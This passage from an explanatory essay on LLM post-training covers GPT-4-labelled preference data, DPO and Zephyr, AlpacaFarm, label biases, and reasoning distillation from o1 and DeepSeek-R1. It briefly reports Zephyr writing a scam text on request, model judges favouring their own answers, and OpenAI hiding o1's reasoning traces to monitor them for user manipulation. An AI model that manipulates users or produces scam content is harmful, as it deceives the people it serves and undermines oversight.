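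GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses uncertainty when it should) and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once, and required a rationale. In separate requests, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and rated it overall. The dataset yields 340,025 ranked pairs, about a quarter as many as Meta's annotators produced for Llama 2.

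The scoring format seems to have mattered. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the four-criteria scores and another on the overall ratings, which GPT-4 had given to one answer at a time. On human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the first predicted the human choice 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. GPT-4 may have scored more consistently when it saw the answers side by side, or four narrow scores may be more precise than one broad one.

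Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk? Answer in one sentence." The answers and scores below are invented.

| Model | Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | "About six minutes in boiling water." | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Four accurate paragraphs on boiling eggs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
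| Alpaca-7B | "Boil it for twelve minutes." | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Pythia-12B | A list of further questions about eggs | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, but a team at Hugging Face kept only one pair when it used the dataset to train a chat model that same month (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). The answer with the highest mean score, here GPT-3.5-Turbo's, became the chosen one. The team picked the rejected answer at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

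The random pick determines what the student learns from this prompt. If the pick is Llama 2's answer, the student learns to keep to one sentence, and if it is Alpaca's, the student learns to prefer six minutes to twelve. Neither pair includes the scores or GPT-4's reasons, so a score gap of 0.75 counts as much as a gap of 2.5.

### Zephyr and direct preference optimisation

Zephyr-7B started from Mistral 7B, an open base model. The first stage was SFT on UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. After training on all of it, the model capitalised words incorrectly and tended to open answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered it to about 200,000 dialogues.

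The second stage used the UltraFeedback pairs and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method then five months old. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train on preference pairs without building a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

Their derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without drifting far from the fine-tuned model, here called the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The model that strikes the best balance is

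$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

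The loss for training a reward model, $L_{\text{RM}}$, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting the rest into $L_{\text{RM}}$, with the student $p$ in place of $p^*$, gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

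The first fraction is the probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ under the student, divided by its probability before this stage began. The second is the same ratio for the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss falls when the first ratio grows relative to the second. As in $L_{\text{RM}}$, $\sigma$ turns the difference into a predicted probability, and $\beta$ controls how far the student's probabilities have to shift before that prediction gets close to 0 or 1. Tunstall and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1.

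Take the egg question, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's sentence as the chosen answer and Llama 2's four paragraphs as the rejected one. Before training, the student and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen from −20 to −18, and that of the rejected answer has fallen from −150 to −158. Then

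$$0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.0, \qquad \sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$$

This pair has less effect on the student as the student learns the right order, because the effect is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. It would also be 0.31 if the chosen answer had become less likely, with its log-probability falling by 2, while the rejected answer's fell by 12.

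Every preference pair used to train Zephyr came from other models' answers, so the Hugging Face team didn't have to generate text from Zephyr during training or collect new comparisons of its answers. When training Llama 2, Meta had collected new comparisons for each new version of the model. The Hugging Face experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

### How Zephyr compared with Llama 2 Chat

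Llama 2 Chat 70B was the strongest open model trained on human comparisons, and it had ten times as many parameters. GPT-4 graded the first two tests in the table, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rated a model's answer above text-davinci-003's. The other four are multiple-choice tests with fixed answers.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
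|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 6.86 |
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.4 | 69.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.0 | 67.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.4 | 44.9 |

Zephyr matched the larger model in chat but trailed it on most tests of knowledge, and it was well behind the proprietary models in maths and coding. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 7.94 overall on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. Tunstall and colleagues did no safety work, and when they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one with a disclaimer at the end.

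The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence for model-made labels than it looks. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and graded the test, and the team acknowledges that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it. Mistral 7B was also an unusually good base model for its size, comparable on many benchmarks to a LLaMA model with 34 billion parameters, so pretraining had closed part of the gap before any distillation.

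A comparison within the Zephyr project shows more clearly what the judgements added. After SFT on UltraChat, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO over the UltraFeedback pairs raised this to 7.00, while continuing SFT on only the best-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered it to 6.19. So the student gained from learning which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, but not from copying the preferred answers alone. On AlpacaEval, one pass of DPO barely changed the score, from 85.7% to 86.1%, and the final model needed three passes to reach 90.6%. DPO also depended on the initial SFT, without which the model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and had trouble with the basic format of a conversation.

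Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. Training a 13-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model built on UltraFeedback raised its average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average on eleven knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 63.3 to 64.3. Preference training of this kind mostly changed how much people and judges liked the answers, much as imitation had in the Berkeley experiments, though that improvement is still valuable to a company selling an assistant.

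### AlpacaFarm: two sets of labels for the same answers

Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat differ in too many ways to show whether GPT-4's labels are as good as people's. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) varied only the source of the labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples and used the resulting model to write pairs of answers to 10,000 further instructions. Crowd workers and OpenAI's models each labelled the pairs.

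The human labels cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, and came from the 16 of 34 candidates who passed a screening test. Simulated labels cost $6 per thousand, one fiftieth as much. Dubois and colleagues wanted a more careful judge for evaluation, which cost $12 per thousand, one twenty-fifth of the human price. That judge agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single crowd worker judged against the majority of three others.

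AlpacaFarm was mainly meant to let researchers test training methods cheaply before paying for human data, so its simulated annotators had to be as inconsistent as real ones. It used 13 annotators built from different models and prompts and, for training, flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Methods ranked in nearly the same order under simulation as they did with people, with a correlation of 0.98.

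They also asked whether simulated labels could train a model that people would like. Crowd workers compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training after SFT | Wins with human raters |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 13 simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |

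GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did, 6 points against 11. That gap is not large for a test of this size, where each figure has a margin of nearly 2 points. The experiments also used equal numbers of labels, although a developer could have bought several hundred thousand model labels for the $3,000 that bought 10,000 human ones.

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt was much more consistent than people. Its labels varied by 0.10 on their measure, against 0.35 for the crowd workers. Yet the more consistent labels produced the less popular model. This fits a rule of thumb that Lambert repeats in his lecture slides, that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. More labels would have helped only up to a point, because they average out noise but don't correct a judge's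 consistent bias, which the student model learns.

### Biases and errors in the labels

A preference for longer answers is the best-documented bias in model judgements, and in AlpacaFarm the crowd workers shared it with the simulated annotators. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers with a reward model raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Switching back to human labellers would not have removed this bias, though a developer can instruct annotators to watch for it.

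Self-preference is a bias more specific to model judges. Lambert cites research showing that language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged answers from 17 models, including itself. If it favoured its own answers, students trained on the dataset would have learned to write like GPT-4 even when another model's answer was better.

GPT-4's judgement was also less reliable on questions that have a correct answer. Cui and colleagues had three students label 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. GPT-4's verdicts diverged from the students' on reasoning questions, so the researchers had an expert work out the correct answers. The expert's results were close to the students' majority verdicts, while GPT-4 had given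 the model under test too many losses.

Later work found that many of the dataset's pairs may be in the wrong order, in which case DPO pushes the student towards the worse answer. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rescored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answer got the higher score in only about 70–80% of pairs. This does not prove that the remaining labels are wrong, because reward models also make mistakes and some pairs were probably near-ties. The proportion was similar for HelpSteer, which has human ratings, so whatever the fault is, it is not confined to GPT-4. Filtering did help. A mixture that the researchers selected from all five datasets, partly by dropping doubtful pairs, outperformed the best single dataset and was 30% smaller.

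Even so, the labels were useful. Djuhera and colleagues trained two newer open models on UltraFeedback and raised their averages over 14 benchmarks by 1.3 and 1.8 points. HelpSteer's human ratings raised them by 0.4 and 0.5, but HelpSteer is a much smaller dataset.

Agreement between model judges and people has since risen. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data, includes a check on 300 prompts. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time and with model judges around 80% of the time, with a high of 90%. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. They may all be good judges, or they may share biases, in which case a developer who adds a second model to check the first would learn less than expected.

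### Who needs a stronger judge

Dubois and colleagues assumed a judge much more powerful than the model being trained, and pointed out that nobody building a state-of-the-art model has one. A leader has to rely on people, its own models, or answers that a program can check, while a follower can use the leader's model as its judge. In 2023 that model was GPT-4, given the threshold Lambert sets for such work.

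The requirement has since become much easier to meet. The judge in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) was Qwen-3-32B, an open model that a developer can run without any leader's permission. Its labels produced large gains in 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. A follower that wants cheap preference labels for ordinary chat therefore no longer has to query a closed model. This may not hold for harder tasks, as some followers reportedly still used Claude as a grader in 2026.

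### The same budget spent on people or on models

Banerjee and colleagues also provide the most direct recent comparison of human and synthetic preference data. They compared the two at equal spending, whereas earlier studies had mostly matched the number of examples, which hides synthetic data's main attraction, its low price. They trained three open base models, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO, to be helpful in conversation or to summarise Reddit posts. They priced a human example at $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowd workers for an earlier dataset, and a synthetic one at one to two cents. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human examples or, for the helpfulness task, about 98,000 synthetic ones.

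On helpfulness, the models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Those trained on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human comparisons, barely improved on the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. In summarisation, human data never caught up with synthetic data. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples and needed about 6,000 to recover. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

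These results compare whole datasets, not just labels. In the synthetic sets, a model wrote the prompts and answers as well as judging them, and the students trained on those answers. The human summarisation data dates from 2020, so its summaries may be worse than a recent model's, however carefully people ranked them. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the final grades. In a check of only 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. The price of $1.30 per human judgement is low compared with Lambert's estimate for 2026, so expert labels would make the human data look even more expensive.

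The shape of the curves may matter more than the exact crossing point. Synthetic data from one small generator and one judge stopped adding new information early, while on helpfulness the human data was still improving the models at the largest budget tested. Llama 2 used human comparisons on a far larger scale. A university group and a frontier laboratory could therefore reasonably buy different data based on the same curves.

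That would help explain why frontier laboratories, by Lambert's account, still prize their human preference data even though academic studies have repeatedly found synthetic data about as good. He recommends starting with synthetic data and expects most projects to add human data as they grow. His account of the laboratories is an interpretation, since they publish little about their preference data. He is also unsure what gives human data its advantage. It might come more from real users' prompts and the feedback implicit in their behaviour than from paid labels, or it might come from finer control over how a product behaves, which nobody has studied properly.

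Some later studies divide the work, sending most comparisons to a model and the difficult ones to people. This combination did better than either alone on a broad set of tests that includes reasoning. A follower using it would still need skilled annotators, though far fewer than Meta hired for Llama 2.

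## 2025: Reasoning learned from a stronger model's worked solutions

Orca's results suggested that a student can learn to reason from a teacher's worked solutions, but the experiment could not isolate the effect. Better evidence came with models that write long reasoning traces before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI kept the traces hidden. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with traces anyone could read, which did about as well on the same exam. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on the same kind of trace.

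### What a trace contains

DeepSeek published some of its training examples in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its paper. The task in one maths problem is to find the only whole number $n$ for which the minimum of a certain sum of $n$ square roots is also a whole number. The answer is 12. In the trace, the model first represents the sum as a path of sloping segments, then uses calculus to find that the minimum is $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. It writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. It then sets $n^4+289=m^2$, so that $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$, tries both ways of factoring 289, gets $m=145$ and $n=12$, and checks the result by substituting 12 into the formula.

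After the trace comes a tidy solution for the reader, which goes from the set-up to 12 and leaves out the second look at the formula and the final substitution. A student that trains only on tidy solutions practises writing them, but it will eventually make a mistake on a new problem, and tidy solutions contain no examples of noticing one. DeepSeek similarly criticizes human-written solutions for often leaving out reflection and checking.

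OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so followers could collect its tidy solutions but not the reasoning that led to them. OpenAI's main argument was about safety. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs that the model was manipulating users, which meant not training them to follow company policy, and it did not want users to see such unfiltered text. It also listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Users saw a model-written summary of the traces. Developers who paid for o1 through the API saw less, and Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI still billed them for the hidden tokens. Frank Landymore reported in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* that people who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning received warnings that they could lose access.

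Competitors still learned from the announcement that the approach worked, even if they did not learn the training method. OpenAI wrote that it had trained o1 through reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think.

### The interval from o1 to R1

R1 followed about four months after OpenAI's announcement. On the 2024 AIME it scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. The 2025 exam is a better test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained the model. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%. R1 also trailed on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, where it scored 71.5% against the 77.3% OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

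In competition maths, the lag was roughly four months, measured from release to release. The true lag was longer, because OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without example traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, bears directly on whether a follower needs a teacher model. DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning to its own 671-billion-parameter pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first using supervised fine-tuning or example traces from people or another model.

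DeepSeek trained the model on about 80,000 questions in maths, coding, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check. For a maths problem, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it did not. For a coding problem, the model's code had to pass hidden tests. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

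For each question the model writes a group of attempts, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm makes every token of an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference model. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on what the model learns.

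RLVR can only build on solutions that the model already finds some of the time. It also gets little information from each attempt, because a single right-or-wrong reward may cover thousands of tokens. A student that copies a teacher's trace instead has a target at every token, even on problems it could not have solved by itself.

R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its traces, although nobody had given it examples of checking its work. By DeepSeek's figures, this run took 101,000 GPU-hours, worth about $202,000 at rental prices, on top of the much larger cost of pretraining the base model.

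One objection is that the base model had already been trained on such traces. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately put synthetic data into pretraining, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Later allegations about R1's training data concern deliberate collection. To test whether reasoning can develop without such exposure, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from o1's traces. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. That was still far below R1-Zero's score, so the test supports the claim that reasoning can develop without o1's traces, but doesn't show that it can reach R1-Zero's level without them.

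R1-Zero therefore shows that a teacher's traces save effort but aren't essential, at least if a developer has a strong base model, plenty of checkable problems and enough computing power to generate millions of attempts. Many followers don't meet those conditions. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to produce meaningful gains on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. Tasks such as writing have none, so DeepSeek still used human annotators to create training data for them.

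### R1 and its small starting set

R1-Zero solved problems well but was a poor assistant. Its traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model with a small set of readable traces from R1-Zero. It sampled several solutions to each of thousands of prompts and kept the correct, legible ones. Humans contributed to this step by editing. Annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

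The later stages alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last column shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a newer version of the chat test Zephyr did well on.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, SFT on the small starting set | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
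| Dev3 | Base model, SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3, reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Dev1 and Dev3 are also distillation experiments, with DeepSeek as both leader and follower. Training on thousands of traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Fine-tuning alone on 800,000 samples raised it to 78.1%, a little above both R1-Zero and Dev2, the version that had supplied the traces. Conditions for distillation were close to ideal, since the teacher and student were the same size and came from the same pretrained model.

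### The students

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from other developers on the same samples. About 395,000 of the samples were maths problems, 211,000 were coding tasks, 178,000 were general requests such as writing and translation, and 20,000 covered science and logic. For the reasoning samples, which came from the Dev2 stage, DeepSeek had generated several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones. The maths samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 38 for the demonstrations labelers wrote for InstructGPT. The full set had about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the Berkeley imitation experiments of 2023.

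| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
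| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 contains competition math problems that are mostly easier than the AIME's, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. All scores are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

These tests have fixed answers, so fluent style cannot explain the scores, as it did for many of the ChatGPT imitations. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by a wide margin at maths. It was well behind GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, though its rating on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 954, against 759 for GPT-4o and 717 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students did best in the areas with the most training data. On GPQA, which requires a lot of specialist knowledge, even the 70-billion-parameter student only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not write long traces.

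Student size made a large difference up to about 14 billion parameters and much less beyond that. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on the AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, perhaps because the two families had different amounts of maths in their pretraining data.

To test whether the student models needed a teacher, DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's training method to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems.

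| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |

The first two rows use the same base model, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The distilled model scored higher on every test, by 26 points on the AIME, and took far less computing. DeepSeek concluded that small models may not match distilled ones even with enormous amounts of the kind of reinforcement learning it had used. It added that going beyond the existing frontier, where there is no teacher model to learn from, may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

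However, the comparison rests on one run with one set of training choices, and a better recipe might have closed some of the gap. Developers can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning but expected that adding it would help substantially. Two groups later added it to the 7-billion-parameter student, producing AceReason and Skywork-OR1. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested these models on 12 benchmarks. AceReason averaged 52.9 and Skywork-OR1 averaged 51.6, compared with 42.9 for the original student.

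### How few traces are enough

Several groups asked whether a follower needs anywhere near 800,000 samples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality, with a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples, and the resulting model beat o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September 2024, by up to 27% in relative terms on competition maths. On the 2024 AIME, s1 scored 57%, compared with the 44.6% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead of Gemini.

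Part of that score came from a technique called budget forcing, which is applied while the model is answering. When the model is about to stop thinking, the program adds the word "Wait" to its text, and the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The program can also cut the thinking short. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems on a 30-problem exam. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) found that longer thinking appears to help such models largely because a tight limit on length makes them worse. Models like R1, which learned to think for longer through reinforcement learning, exceed their earlier best when they do so. On this account, s1 reproduced the appearance of o1's scaling but not most of the actual improvement, though 50% without any intervention is still a striking result for 1,000 examples.

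*LIMO* (2025) also relied on a small set of around 1,000 hand-picked hard problems. Its full title, *Less is More for Reasoning*, echoes LIMA, which had made the same argument about chat. NovaSky's Sky-T1 took its traces from Alibaba's QwQ and many of its coding questions from public collections. As Guha and colleagues point out, projects like s1 and Sky-T1 trained their models in nearly the same way as an ordinary chat assistant, so the gains had to come from the data.

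More data still helped the 32-billion-parameter R1 student, which had almost the same starting point as s1 and scored 72.6% on the AIME. The effect was much stronger at 7 billion parameters, where Guha and colleagues trained a series of models on growing sets of traces. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.3% with 17,000 examples to 29.3% with 114,000 and 60.7% with about a million. The larger sets were also better in other ways, so size does not explain the whole rise. Even so, a thousand traces seem to be enough only for a student that is already fairly large and capable.

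### Whether the base model already has the skill

A popular explanation for the small-data results is that the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights, and fine-tuning teaches the model to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that this must be the case if 1,000 examples suffice to build a competitive reasoning model. DeepSeek gives a related account of R1-Zero, in which V3-Base could already produce plausible solutions because it was pretrained on a lot of maths and code, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

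If that were the full story, a follower with a good base model would gain little from a teacher that it could not get for itself. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for a difference between the two routes by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time,

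$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, it measures accuracy. With hundreds, it comes closer to measuring what the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. Then suppose reinforcement learning raises its success rate on one problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, so the model is far more useful to someone who asks once. But average pass@256 falls to 50%, because the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

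Yue and colleagues found that RLVR behaved much like this, making models more accurate without taking them beyond what the base model could solve in enough attempts. They got a different result for distillation when they compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which started from the same base. The student's pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every number of attempts, and they concluded that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

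The finding about the student has held up better than the explanation for it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate reasoning patterns from knowledge. It trained its own student on a teacher's solutions, but only to questions that the base model could already answer correctly some of the time, so the student could copy the teacher's way of reasoning without learning much new knowledge. It compared this student with DeepSeek's student and the base model, and concluded that distillation extends what a model can solve by adding knowledge the model lacked. However, the restricted student also learned from easier questions, which could account for some of the difference.

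The result for RLVR is more contested. A base model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and lucky guesses are easier on AIME because its answers are whole numbers below 1,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that scored the reasoning as well as the answer and found a real gain from RLVR. It also cites studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. The paper argues that the order of the training problems matters, and that a curriculum based on what each model can currently solve extends its abilities beyond those of its base model. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be due more to the training runs of early 2025 than to RLVR itself.

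For a follower, ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is still an easier way past the base model's limits than reinforcement learning, which can also get there with enough care and computing. But fine-tuning works only if the traces cover what the student is missing. A thousand well-chosen examples can bring out ability that pretraining has left unused, but they can't teach the student much new knowledge.

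### OpenThoughts and the choice of teacher

Most projects in early 2025 used R1 as the teacher because it was the strongest model with visible traces. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to test that choice and nearly every other step in making a reasoning dataset. In each, they changed one step, generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, coding and science. They set aside four other tests until the end.

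The source of the questions mattered a good deal. With R1 answering in every case, training on the best set of maths questions gave an average score of 58.8 on the maths tests, and training on the lowest-ranked set gave 38.6. A language model wrote the questions in the best set, while people wrote those in the runner-up, which scored 58.5. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. Sampling up to 16 answers to the same question was an effective way to get more data, which suits a follower with few good problems and a large budget for queries.

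None of the tested methods for filtering out wrong answers gave a significant improvement. This may be because student models learn mostly from how a trace proceeds rather than by copying correct solutions, since a long trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. The experiments did not test this explanation.

More surprisingly, Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, produced better students than R1, although it scored lower than R1 on the target tests. They used QwQ-32B to generate 1.2 million examples for their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, which scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, 15 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. They also report a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, but much of it probably comes from how they ran the test, since they measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student and DeepSeek had reported 49.1%.

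For a follower, the best available teacher was an open model about a twentieth the size of R1. If this held in general, hiding its best model's traces would protect a leader's position much less, because followers would not want to learn from that model anyway. Later studies suggest that it holds mainly for small student models.

### When a strong teacher makes a weaker student

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired a range of teachers with a range of students, including newer Qwen3 models, and found no simple rule for choosing a teacher by size or family. QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. A student with 3 billion parameters usually did poorly with R1 as its teacher, and a student with 14 billion gained little from a reasoning model with 4 billion. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were often worse teachers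 for these students, possibly because their traces differ from what models from other families tend to produce.

Small models, often defined as those with under 10 billion parameters, may learn better from short, simple solutions than from long ones. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) discusses this pattern as the small model learnability gap and attributes it to reinforcement learning, which rewards a teacher for solving problems but not for being easy to follow. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that even a little data with long reasoning traces can make small students much worse.

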